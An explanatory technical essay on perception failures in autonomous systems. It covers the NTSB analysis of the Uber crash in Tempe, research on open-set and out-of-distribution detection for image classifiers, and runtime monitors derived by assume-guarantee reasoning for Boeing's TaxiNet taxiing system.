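At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. At 1.2 seconds, there was no longer room, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. By design, it then withheld emergency braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had begun to slow earlier only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

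### How the class determined the path

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal that depended on the object's class. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software gave a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving with the traffic in that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and ignored them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. This amounts to a closed-world assumption about motion, in which anything not known to be moving is assumed to be at rest.

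The tracking history could have corrected these guesses, but the software stopped using it whenever the class changed. It then treated Herzberg as a new object with only one known position, which is not enough to calculate a velocity.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's measurements shows that a straight line through Herzberg's past positions would have predicted the danger almost four seconds before impact, without any information about what she was. Between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, she walked from about 3 m to about 6 m from the median, a speed of about 1.8 m/s. That brought her to the edge of the left lane, which was 4.1 m wide. At the same speed she would cross it in 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. The lidar did detect her partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

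Dropping the history also hid the software's mistakes. A monitor could have compared each predicted position with the next measured one and noticed that a "stationary" object had moved, but an object treated as new has no earlier prediction to compare. The effect resembles resetting a CUSUM to zero after every few readings.

The software had a class for pedestrians, but it assigned no goal to those away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed velocity that they would cross there if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

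### Correct measurements, wrong model

The driving system reported no sensor failure during the trip, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. If the lidar had failed, the system would have alerted the operator and handed over control. A sensor check would have found nothing wrong, because the sensors measured Herzberg's position well enough. The error arose afterwards, when the software used those measurements to classify her and then used the class to predict her path.

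The car was also within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions a system is designed to operate in. It was driving on a dry road, along a route Uber had mapped, at no more than the permitted 45 mph, and Uber allowed tests at night. These conditions restrict where and when the car drives, but not who crosses the road in front of it.

A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk was a familiar event for Uber that the software's design left out, though it might look like an ontological gap, something for which the model has no category. The company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that over 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections, away from crosswalks.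 He declined to call the crash an accident because it was predictable.

### The other assumptions

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Its deceleration was limited to 7 m/s² and could increase by only 5 m/s² each second. If braking within these limits could not prevent the collision, the system slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

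These limits mattered more than the delay. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly, it would have lost about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph. It would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39.

The design relied on the operator to intervene. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34 per cent of her driving time looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again 1 second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

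It also describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. People are poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and they get worse as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Improving the software therefore makes the operator less reliable, so an engineer cannot treat the two as independent safeguards and multiply their failure probabilities.

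Uber had also removed other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

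Nobody at Uber's self-driving division had the sole job of assessing these risks together. The division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

### The Board's findings and the changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the Board attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The Board asked federal regulators to require developers to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require developers to apply before testing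 and to review their applications.

Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the system brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s² per second. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

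In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This shows that the changes fix the failure that prompted them, but it is weaker evidence that the software can handle other kinds of road user that do not fit its classes.

### Treating every unknown object as an obstacle

A rule requiring the car to avoid anything it could not classify would not, on its own, have changed much in Tempe. For much of the time the software misclassified Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle, so the rule would not have applied. When it classified her as "other", she was outside the car's lane until the last 1.5 seconds, and then the software treated her as a stationary obstacle that it could drive around. A useful rule has to cover misclassified objects and require the software to predict how unknown ones will move.

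Class-free obstacle detection tries to do both. The software divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which of them contain something solid, without identifying what it is. It then predicts which cells will be occupied a few seconds later. *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of this kind from the self-driving company Waabi. The model learns from cameras, lidar and radar without human labels, and separates anything that stands above the road from the road surface. In the paper's examples, it detected an excavator, fallen traffic cones and an open car door. It also found rare objects in a dataset that it had not trained on. Methods that search an image for a named object performed poorly on such objects, even when given an exact description.

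Motion is harder to obtain than shape. Sykora and colleagues train TriO's estimates of present motion on radar, which measures how fast an object moves towards or away from the sensor. A pedestrian crossing at right angles in front of a car hardly does either, so radar misses most of her speed. The car also needs her successive positions, which Uber's software discarded. TriO is also trained on future occupancy, so it can learn about sideways motion from that.

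The objects that TriO separated from the ground also included two pigeons and some rubbish. Although it is correct to detect such objects, braking hard for them may be wrong. Aurora (2021), a developer of self-driving vehicles, gives the example of a car that mistakes a cloud of exhaust for an obstacle and suddenly stops. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not state how many of these 25 collisions followed sudden braking, but they show that the traffic behind a test car is a real hazard.

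A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let p be the probability that an unknown object is dangerous to hit, H the harm from hitting it if it is, and B the expected harm from a needless hard stop. Braking is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B/(B + H)

If H is 100 times B, the car should brake whenever p exceeds 1 in 101. On a road where only one unknown object in 50 is dangerous, a car that cannot tell which ones are dangerous should brake for all of them, and 49 of every 50 stops will be needless. Better information about the objects reduces the number of needless stops, and a gentler response makes each one less harmful, which lowers B. When the lidar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 100 m away. Braking at only 2 m/s² from then on would have brought it almost to a standstill before it reached her. But she was still well outside the car's lane, and a car that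 slowed like this for everything unidentified near the road would make little progress.

Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Aurora, which now operates self-driving trucks, combined its own designs with those of Uber's self-driving project in one generation of its hardware. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes separate software for sensor readings that the main classifier cannot explain. It checks whether the readings come from a physical object, then computes a learned "avoidance score" from the object's size, motion and likely material. The score should be high for a cinder block and low for a plastic bag. Outside El Paso, a truck steered around a charred trailer that partly blocked its lane, although the software had not been trained on anything like it. If traffic prevents a lane change, a truck may drive over a tumbleweed to avoid dangerous emergency braking.

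These examples come from the company and do not include rates of missed hazards or needless stops. The score is also learned from training data, so an unfamiliar object can get a wrong score as well as a wrong class. And if the second program receives only what the first leaves unexplained, it may never examine someone like Herzberg, whom Uber's software repeatedly identified as a vehicle or a bicycle.

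Classifying objects still helps predict how they will move. A parked car and a child standing at the kerb are both stationary, but only the child may suddenly run into the road. In 2021, Aurora described a system that can track an unknown moving object and predict its trajectory, but past motion alone does not show how sharply the object can turn or stop. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, points out that companies keep marketing new modes of personal transport, and that the people who use them move in highly variable ways. A set of classes and predicted paths that was adequate when engineers tested the car can therefore become inadequate even if the software and route stay the same.

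## An image classifier shown classes it was never taught

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, trained a neural network to sort photographs into six classes and then showed it pictures from four more. All ten classes came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images of animals and vehicles. An ordinary classifier has to choose a label from its list, so if trucks are not on the list, it will label a truck as a ship, a frog or something else. Dietterich and Guyer looked for signs inside the network that an object belonged to a new class.

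Such a network first turns an image into a few hundred numbers, called features, many of which are high when the image contains a certain pattern. It then gives each class k a score, the logit, which is a weighted sum of the features z:

ℓₖ = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + …

The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Training had pulled the six known classes outwards into separate clusters, and the novel images mostly lay in the middle. This may be surprising, since one might expect a new kind of object to have unusual features that place it far from all the training data. On average, about 10 features exceeded 1 for images of known classes, compared with only 6 for novel ones.

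Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that detectors based on logits succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than anything new in the image. A truck activates few of the features the network learned for frogs and ships, so all its logits are low.

They tested this on larger photographs, with eight known classes and seven novel ones. They blurred the object in each known image to find which features depended on the object rather than the background. In the novel image with the lowest top score, features that normally signal the object's presence and count in favour of the class reduced the logit by 6.2 compared with an average image of that class. The other three types of object-related feature together reduced it by only 1.3. Across all 857 novel images, the presence features explained virtually all the variation in the novelty score.

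The hypothesis also predicts mistakes. A known object that is partly hidden loses familiar features, so the detector can mistake it for a novel one. Blurred known objects were in fact almost indistinguishable from novel ones. The detector also misses a novel object when a familiar one in the same picture keeps the top logit high.

### Open-set recognition and open-space risk

Open-set recognition is classification with one more possible answer, "unknown", for inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalised it in 2013 with a quantity they called open-space risk. Open space is the region far from all training examples of a class. Let f(x) be 1 where a classifier accepts x as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere, let O be the open space, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. The open-space risk is

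R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

or the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. An open-set recogniser must keep this share low while still classifying the known examples correctly.

Suppose one feature ranges from 0 to 20, and all the training images of cats fall between 4 and 6. A classifier that accepts everything above 3 as a cat covers a range of 17, of which 15 is open space, so its risk is 88 per cent. One that accepts only values from 3.5 to 6.5 has a risk of 33 per cent. An ordinary logit resembles the first classifier, because it keeps rising as its positively weighted features increase. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) notes that deep networks fail Scheirer's definition even if they reject images with a low top probability.

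Open-space risk measures volume because nobody knows where new classes will fall. A novel image with a feature value of 5 would look exactly like a cat to the classifier, and the formula does not count it.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection covers any input from a different distribution than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes semantic shifts, which bring in new classes, from covariate shifts, which leave the labels correct. A noisy photograph of a dog may be out of distribution, but "dog" is still the right answer, so an open-set recogniser should accept it. Many researchers use "OOD detection" to mean detecting new classes.

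The two fields also tend to use different tests. OOD research often takes its unfamiliar images from a separate dataset. In lecture slides, Dietterich (2021) objects that this rarely matches real use. A network that reads handwritten postcodes is unlikely to receive pictures of clothes, though its camera or lighting may change. But a system that identifies insects in streams will regularly receive images of species that were not in its training data.

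### How to score an image

Most detectors compute a single score for each image and reject the image if the score is too low. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar image, and pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ) is the softmax probability of class k.

| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | maxₖ pₖ | one class gets nearly all the probability |
| Maximum logit | maxₖ ℓₖ | at least one class has strong support |
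| Energy (sign reversed) | log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ) | at least one class has strong support |
| Mahalanobis | −minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) | the features are close to a class average |
| Nearest neighbour | −‖z − z₍ₘ₎‖ | the m-th closest training image is near |
| Density | log p(x) | a model of the training images gives x a high density |

The softmax probability depends only on differences between logits. Suppose a familiar image has logits 8, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and an unfamiliar one has 5, −1, −1, −1, −1 and −1 because it lacks familiar features. The maximum softmax probability is 0.988 for both images, since every logit has dropped by the same amount. The maximum logit falls from 8 to 5 and the energy score from 8.01 to 5.01, so these two scores still reflect the missing features.

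In the Mahalanobis score, μₖ is the average feature vector of class k and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within a class. With a single feature, the formula gives the squared number of standard deviations between the input's feature and the nearest class average. Nearest-neighbour scores don't assume that the features follow a bell curve, but the detector has to store the training features.

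### Why a density model can favour a blank image

Density models sometimes rate strange images as more likely than the ones they were trained on, even though density seems the most natural score because it directly measures how well an image fits the training data. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, attribute these ratings to the difference between high density and typicality.

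Suppose each of the 3,072 values in an image with 32 × 32 pixels and three colours is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 stands for medium grey. The uniformly grey image has the highest density, higher than that of a typical image by a factor of e¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷. But the squared length ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1, so practically every image this process produces has a length close to √3072, or about 55, while the grey image has length 0. The process will never produce the grey image because there is so little volume around it.

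Barkley and colleagues therefore use a detector that measures typicality. Let s(x) be the gradient of the log density, and κ(x) its curvature, the sum of the second derivatives with the sign reversed. The detector computes

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x)

and checks whether T has a value that is common among known images. In the example, s(x) = −x and κ = 3,072, so a typical image has a T of about 1 and the grey image has a T of 0.

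Li and colleagues raise a more general objection. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is novel are

P(novel | x) / P(known | x) = [p(x | novel) / p(x | known)] × [P(novel) / P(known)]

A density model supplies only p(x | known), which is little help in estimating the ratio without the numerator. A rare view of a known object and a new object can have the same density. They also found that a better density model can be a worse detector. As they deliberately distorted the covariances in a model of image features, the model fit the known data less well but got steadily better at detecting OOD images. They accept that typicality is closer to what a detector needs, but object that its several definitions can lead to different decisions and that the choice among them may be arbitrary.

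### AUROC and false alarms

Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random known image gets a higher score than a random novel one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(known) > s(novel)) + ½ P(s(known) = s(novel))

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows some of Dietterich and Guyer's results.

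| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, easy classes | ImageNet, hard classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.878 | 0.726 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

The researchers had predicted that the Mahalanobis score would perform poorly. It weights each feature by how much that feature varies, whereas a logit uses the features that the classifier has learned are relevant to each class.

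AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to choose one. Another measure, the false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection, sets the threshold so that the detector flags 95 per cent of novel images, then counts how many known images it also flags. Papers often do the reverse. Li and colleagues, for instance, set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of known images, then count the OOD images that are also accepted. Across 14 ImageNet models, scores based on logits accepted more than 60 per cent of OOD images on average.

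A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a high false-alarm rate. If scores for known and novel images follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.883 that catches 95 per cent of novel images also flags 48 per cent of known ones. Reducing false alarms to 5 per cent at the same detection rate requires an AUROC of about 0.99.

### When novel images are rare

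Even a detector that good may be hard to use on the road. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of novel frames and 5 per cent of known ones, and one frame in 10,000 is novel. Among 10,000 frames, it will on average flag 0.95 novel frames and 0.05 × 9,999, or about 500, known ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 499.95) ≈ 0.0019

or about 0.2 per cent. At ten frames a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds.

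In the earlier example of an unknown object on the road, braking was worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeded 1 in 101. Here, a frame that sets off the alarm has only a 1 in 527 chance of being novel, so the car should not brake hard on the alarm alone. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 10,000, about half the alarms would be real. Combining frames is of limited help because successive frames show nearly the same scene and tend to produce the same mistake.

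The same detector would work well for a biologist whose stream samples contain 10 per cent unknown species. About 68 per cent of its alarms would be real, and the false alarms would take up only the biologist's time.

### What a learner can guarantee from known images alone

These figures come from tests on particular novel classes, but a safety argument needs some assurance about classes nobody has tested. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues examine when that is possible. The learner sees only examples of the known classes. It succeeds if, as the examples accumulate, its expected error approaches the lowest that its type of model can achieve, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and novel distributions under consideration.

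If any combination is possible, no learner can do this with any non-trivial type of model. One obstacle is that a known class and a novel class may both produce the same image. The best answer then depends on how often each does so, and the training data contain no information about the novel class.

Fang and colleagues prove that even when known and novel classes do not overlap, learning still fails for models of limited flexibility, which include ordinary neural networks, if the number of possible inputs is infinite. A finite training set always leaves gaps, and any gap could contain unseen images of known classes or a novel class. The number of possible digital images is finite, but it is 256³⁰⁷² even at the size of CIFAR-10. In the simplest finite case, the model must also be able to represent almost every way of dividing the inputs into known and novel.

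Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which learning works. If there are finitely many possible known distributions, the requirement is essentially that a single rule does nearly as well as possible both on the known data and against every novel distribution that could accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic. They strengthen the negative result by showing that without overlap, learning can fail even if the learner chooses how many examples to collect. But they also show that learning becomes possible if every novel input is more than a distance τ from every known one. The learner then uses a nearest-neighbour rule, which accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. This rule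 never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the known data also fit within a region of limited size, the number of examples needed can be fixed in advance.

A safety engineer could use the distance τ as an assumption in a proof, but could not confirm it from images of known classes. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, novel images lay between the known clusters, and the training data did not show how close to a cluster the next new class would fall.

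### A guarantee that uses unlabelled novel images

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, avoid this problem by giving the learner more data. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) It gets a clean set of known images and an unlabelled mixture in which a share α belongs to novel classes, which they call aliens. Any detector that assigns anomaly scores will do. Let F₀(t), Fₘ(t) and Fₐ(t) be the shares of known, mixed and alien images with scores of at most t. Since the mixture consists of known images and aliens,

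Fₘ(t) = (1 − α)F₀(t) + αFₐ(t)

and therefore

Fₐ(t) = [Fₘ(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t)] / α

The learner can thus estimate how many aliens a threshold would miss without knowing which images are aliens. Suppose α is 0.1, and at some threshold 65 per cent of the clean images and 59 per cent of the mixture have lower scores. Then the share of aliens with lower scores is Fₐ = (0.59 − 0.9 × 0.65)/0.1 = 0.05, so an alarm above this threshold catches 95 per cent of aliens and also flags 35 per cent of known images. A poor detector causes more false alarms but does not endanger the detection rate.

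The division by α magnifies errors. If the measured share of the mixture were 60 per cent instead of 59, the estimate of missed aliens would rise from 5 to 15 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the alarm misses at most ε more than the intended share of aliens if both sets contain more than

n = ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

images. With δ and ε both at 0.05, this comes to about 315,000 images for α = 0.1, 35 million for α = 0.01 and 350 billion for the driving example's 1 in 10,000. The bound is loose. In simulations with a target of 98 per cent, 10,000 images with 10 per cent aliens gave an average detection rate of 97.5 per cent. With 100 images and 1 per cent aliens, it was only 71 per cent.

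An upper bound on α can replace its exact value, provided that aliens tend to get higher anomaly scores than known images. However, in tests on six datasets, assuming a share of aliens up to one percentage point too high raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. Liu and colleagues had no method guaranteed to produce an upper bound from the data, so the bound has to come from other knowledge, such as a biologist's earlier surveys.

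The guarantee also assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. That is plausible for insects in one region. The guarantee does not cover a new kind of electric vehicle that goes on sale after the engineers collect their data or, as Liu and colleagues point out, anything an adversary chooses.

### Results with larger networks

Recent progress has come largely from better features. Barkley and colleagues used DINOv3, a large vision model trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and left it unchanged. Their known data were CIFAR-100 and their novel data were CIFAR-10, a difficult pair because the images are similar. Their typicality detector reached an AUROC of 0.943 without class labels. Across 59 combinations of network and task in vision and language, a simple Mahalanobis score without class labels came to match the typicality detector as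 the networks improved. This suggests that the poor Mahalanobis results in Dietterich and Guyer's table were partly due to the features. The choice of network matters too. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2, the previous version, beat other vision foundation models by a large margin on an ImageNet test with nearest-neighbour scores.

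If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.943 would still raise false alarms on 28 per cent of images from known classes when set to detect 95 per cent of those from new ones. The test classes are also new only to the detector, since DINOv3 was almost certainly trained on many pictures of cats and trucks. Dietterich and Guyer had found a similar benefit from broader training on a small scale. When they trained a network on 80 classes in addition to the 10 known ones, its AUROC for detecting 10 others rose from 0.757 to 0.886.

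Results are weaker on images that are rare on the web. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three detectors based on CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, on a specialised task involving almonds. They generally did worse than detectors designed for OOD detection. *MOOD* (2026) tested networks that predict the properties of materials instead of classifying images. Across 264 settings, every detector given no OOD examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score for guessing.

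Benchmarks can also mislead. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, for a detector on scanned documents. The supposedly novel class, memos, was in the training data, so the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 0.911. A check for this error flagged only one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pair. A different flaw can inflate results. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) warns that a detector tuned on some images from an OOD dataset and tested on others from the same dataset may have learned to recognise that dataset. Testing on a dataset that wasn't used for tuning avoids this problem.

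### Do these scores measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the problem. A logit-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose for an image, and a feature-based score measures whether its features are far from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

Images of known classes can be ambiguous, and many ImageNet pictures show several objects and could correctly have more than one label. When Li and colleagues compared these with out-of-distribution images, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier can also be confident about something new. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on dogs. The training task did not require features that separate dogs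 from cats, and the AUROC for detecting dogs with the Mahalanobis score was 0.537.

To find out how much information the features contain, researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both known and out-of-distribution (OOD) features. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a difficult ImageNet test, and the best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle. The researchers call the oracle's shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might get more out of the same features. Much of the gap between the oracle and the detectors arises because the detectors have no information about which features matter for a particular new class.

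The obvious remedies have limits too. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about varied images from outside its known classes improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered images of known classes, which the network should have handled.

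In reply, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work because real data are better behaved than the worst cases in the theorems. Barkley and colleagues' results show that features from a broadly trained network can separate classes that a narrow classifier would confuse, and Li and colleagues themselves recommend extensive pre-training. Balachandran confirms the gap between detectors and an oracle on other data, but adds that some reported failures come from faulty benchmarks. The central argument still holds, because although a network with richer features will confuse fewer new classes with known ones, its users cannot tell from its score on tested classes how it will do on an untested one.

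Dietterich and Guyer also think that a classifier trained on data without the novel classes will inevitably rely on familiarity. They propose adding a detector for generic "interesting image content". The system would then treat a region as suspect if it clearly contains something but activates few learned features, even with a familiar object beside it. This resembles methods for self-driving cars that detect obstacles without needing to know their class.

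## An aircraft that steers by camera: guarding verified perception

Boeing has developed an experimental system that uses a camera and a neural network called TaxiNet to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Unlike the image classifiers discussed so far, which only had to label pictures, TaxiNet affects how an aircraft moves, so engineers have to find out which of its mistakes are harmless and which would steer the aircraft off the taxiway.

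From each picture, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle of its heading in degrees. A controller turns these two numbers into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the steering rule for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s:

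φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the estimated distance, θ the estimated heading and φ the steering angle. If the aircraft is 2 m to one side and pointing straight ahead, it steers about 1.5 degrees back towards the line. If the network always estimates the aircraft's position as 2 m too far left, the aircraft settles 2 m to the right of the line, where both estimates are zero.

### No formula over pixels

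A proof about this loop would normally start from a specification of each component. For TaxiNet, the specification might begin "for every image that shows the aircraft 2 m right of the centre line, the output is close to 2". But an image of 360 × 200 pixels in three colours is a list of 216,000 numbers, and nobody can write a formula that identifies which lists show an aircraft in that position. The same position looks different in rain, at dusk or when the paint is worn. Anyone who had the formula could compute the position with it and would not need the network.

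Engineers use labelled examples instead. Existing tools can sometimes prove that small changes to a particular image barely change the output, but such a proof does not cover the next image.

### Working backwards from the edge of the taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoid the problem by analysing everything except the camera and the network. Their method, assume-guarantee reasoning, splits the system in two. M₁ is the controller and the aircraft's motion, which they can model. M₂ is the camera and TaxiNet, which they cannot. The property P is that the aircraft never strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. They write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for "whenever M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A, that system also satisfies P". The rule is then

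⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

where ∥ means "running together with". If the controller and the aircraft are safe given A, and the camera and network always satisfy A, the whole system is safe.

A program computes A in these steps:

1. It checks M₁ with perfect estimates, to find any faults in the controller itself. There were none.
2. It lets the estimates take any values at all and marks every outcome that violates P as an error.
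3. It works backwards. If a step that the network cannot influence leads to an error, the program marks the state before that step as well.
4. It hides the aircraft's true position, which the system cannot observe directly. A sequence of estimates now counts as an error if it could lead to one.
5. It deletes the error sequences and keeps the rest.

The result is the weakest assumption on the estimates. The modelled aircraft stays safe with any network whose outputs always satisfy this assumption, and the assumption rules out no outputs that would have been safe. Proving that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy it is infeasible, so Păsăreanu and colleagues turn it into a runtime monitor that aborts when an estimate violates it.

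### Which sequences pass

In their smallest model, the taxiway has a left, a centre and a right band, each a little over 5 m wide, and the aircraft points left, straight or right. It starts in the centre, pointing straight. The controller can command it to turn left, go straight or turn right. The table shows four sequences of estimates run through the model.

| Estimates | Commands | What the aircraft does | Monitor |
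|---|---|---|---|
| centre and straight, repeated | straight | stays in the centre | accepts |
| left and straight; centre and straight | right; straight | moves to the right band, then leaves the taxiway | rejects the second estimate |
| left and straight; right and pointing right; right and straight; centre and pointing left | right; left; left; right | moves to the right band, then returns to the centre | accepts |
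| left and straight; centre and pointing right; then centre and straight, repeated | right; left; then straight | moves to the right band and stays there | accepts |

The third sequence starts with one false estimate and continues with three true ones, which bring the aircraft back. The fourth comes from a network that always places the aircraft one band too far left. Every estimate is false, but the monitor correctly accepts them all because the aircraft never leaves the taxiway.

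The monitor for this model has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach safely. With 101 bands, the monitor has 301 states, and the program takes 81.5 seconds to derive it from a model of M₁ with 92,709 states. Păsăreanu and colleagues also extract requirements for single images. For example, when the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable. Their industry partner uses these requirements to help specify the network, because they define its permitted errors without referring to pixels.

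### False estimates that the model cannot expose

The monitor works without access to the aircraft's true position. The modelled aircraft starts from a known place and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the monitor can in effect calculate the position from the commands. If the real aircraft moves differently from the model, that calculation is wrong.

Suppose the camera freezes on a picture taken in the centre of the taxiway, so that TaxiNet keeps reporting "centre and straight" while the aircraft is pointing 10 degrees to the right. The model counts any heading within about 11.7 degrees of the centre line as straight, and it assumes that an aircraft going straight stays in its band. But at 5 m/s the real aircraft drifts sideways at 5 × sin 10°, or about 0.87 m/s, and is 8 m from the line after roughly nine seconds. The monitor raises no alarm. Mitsch and Platzer object that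 shields on a grid ignore continuous motion, and that objection applies here too. Their own model monitor would help little, because it compares predictions with measurements and the only measurements here come from the frozen picture. An independent sensor such as GPS could expose the error.

The monitor also stops the aircraft often. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often the network confuses the bands and headings. At those rates, if errors are independent, the monitor would abort within the first two estimates about 8 per cent of the time. They found that the probability of an abort tends towards 1 over longer runs, though much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

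### Does the measured accuracy still apply?

A less strict analysis uses the network's measured error rates instead of allowing any error. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. In 7,035 of them the aircraft was pointing straight, and the network's estimate was "straight" for 67.5 per cent of these, "left" for 30.4 per cent and "right" for 2.1 per cent. They replaced the camera and network with a random process with these odds, and a model checker then computed the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps this took less than a tenth of a second. But the odds are estimates from a finite sample, and when they tried to compute confidence intervals, they could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

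The computed probability holds only if live images come from the same distribution as the 11,108 images on which engineers measured the network's accuracy. An aircraft therefore needs a second guard that checks whether the current image resembles those images. The OOD scores described earlier are attempts at such a guard, but they produce many false alarms.

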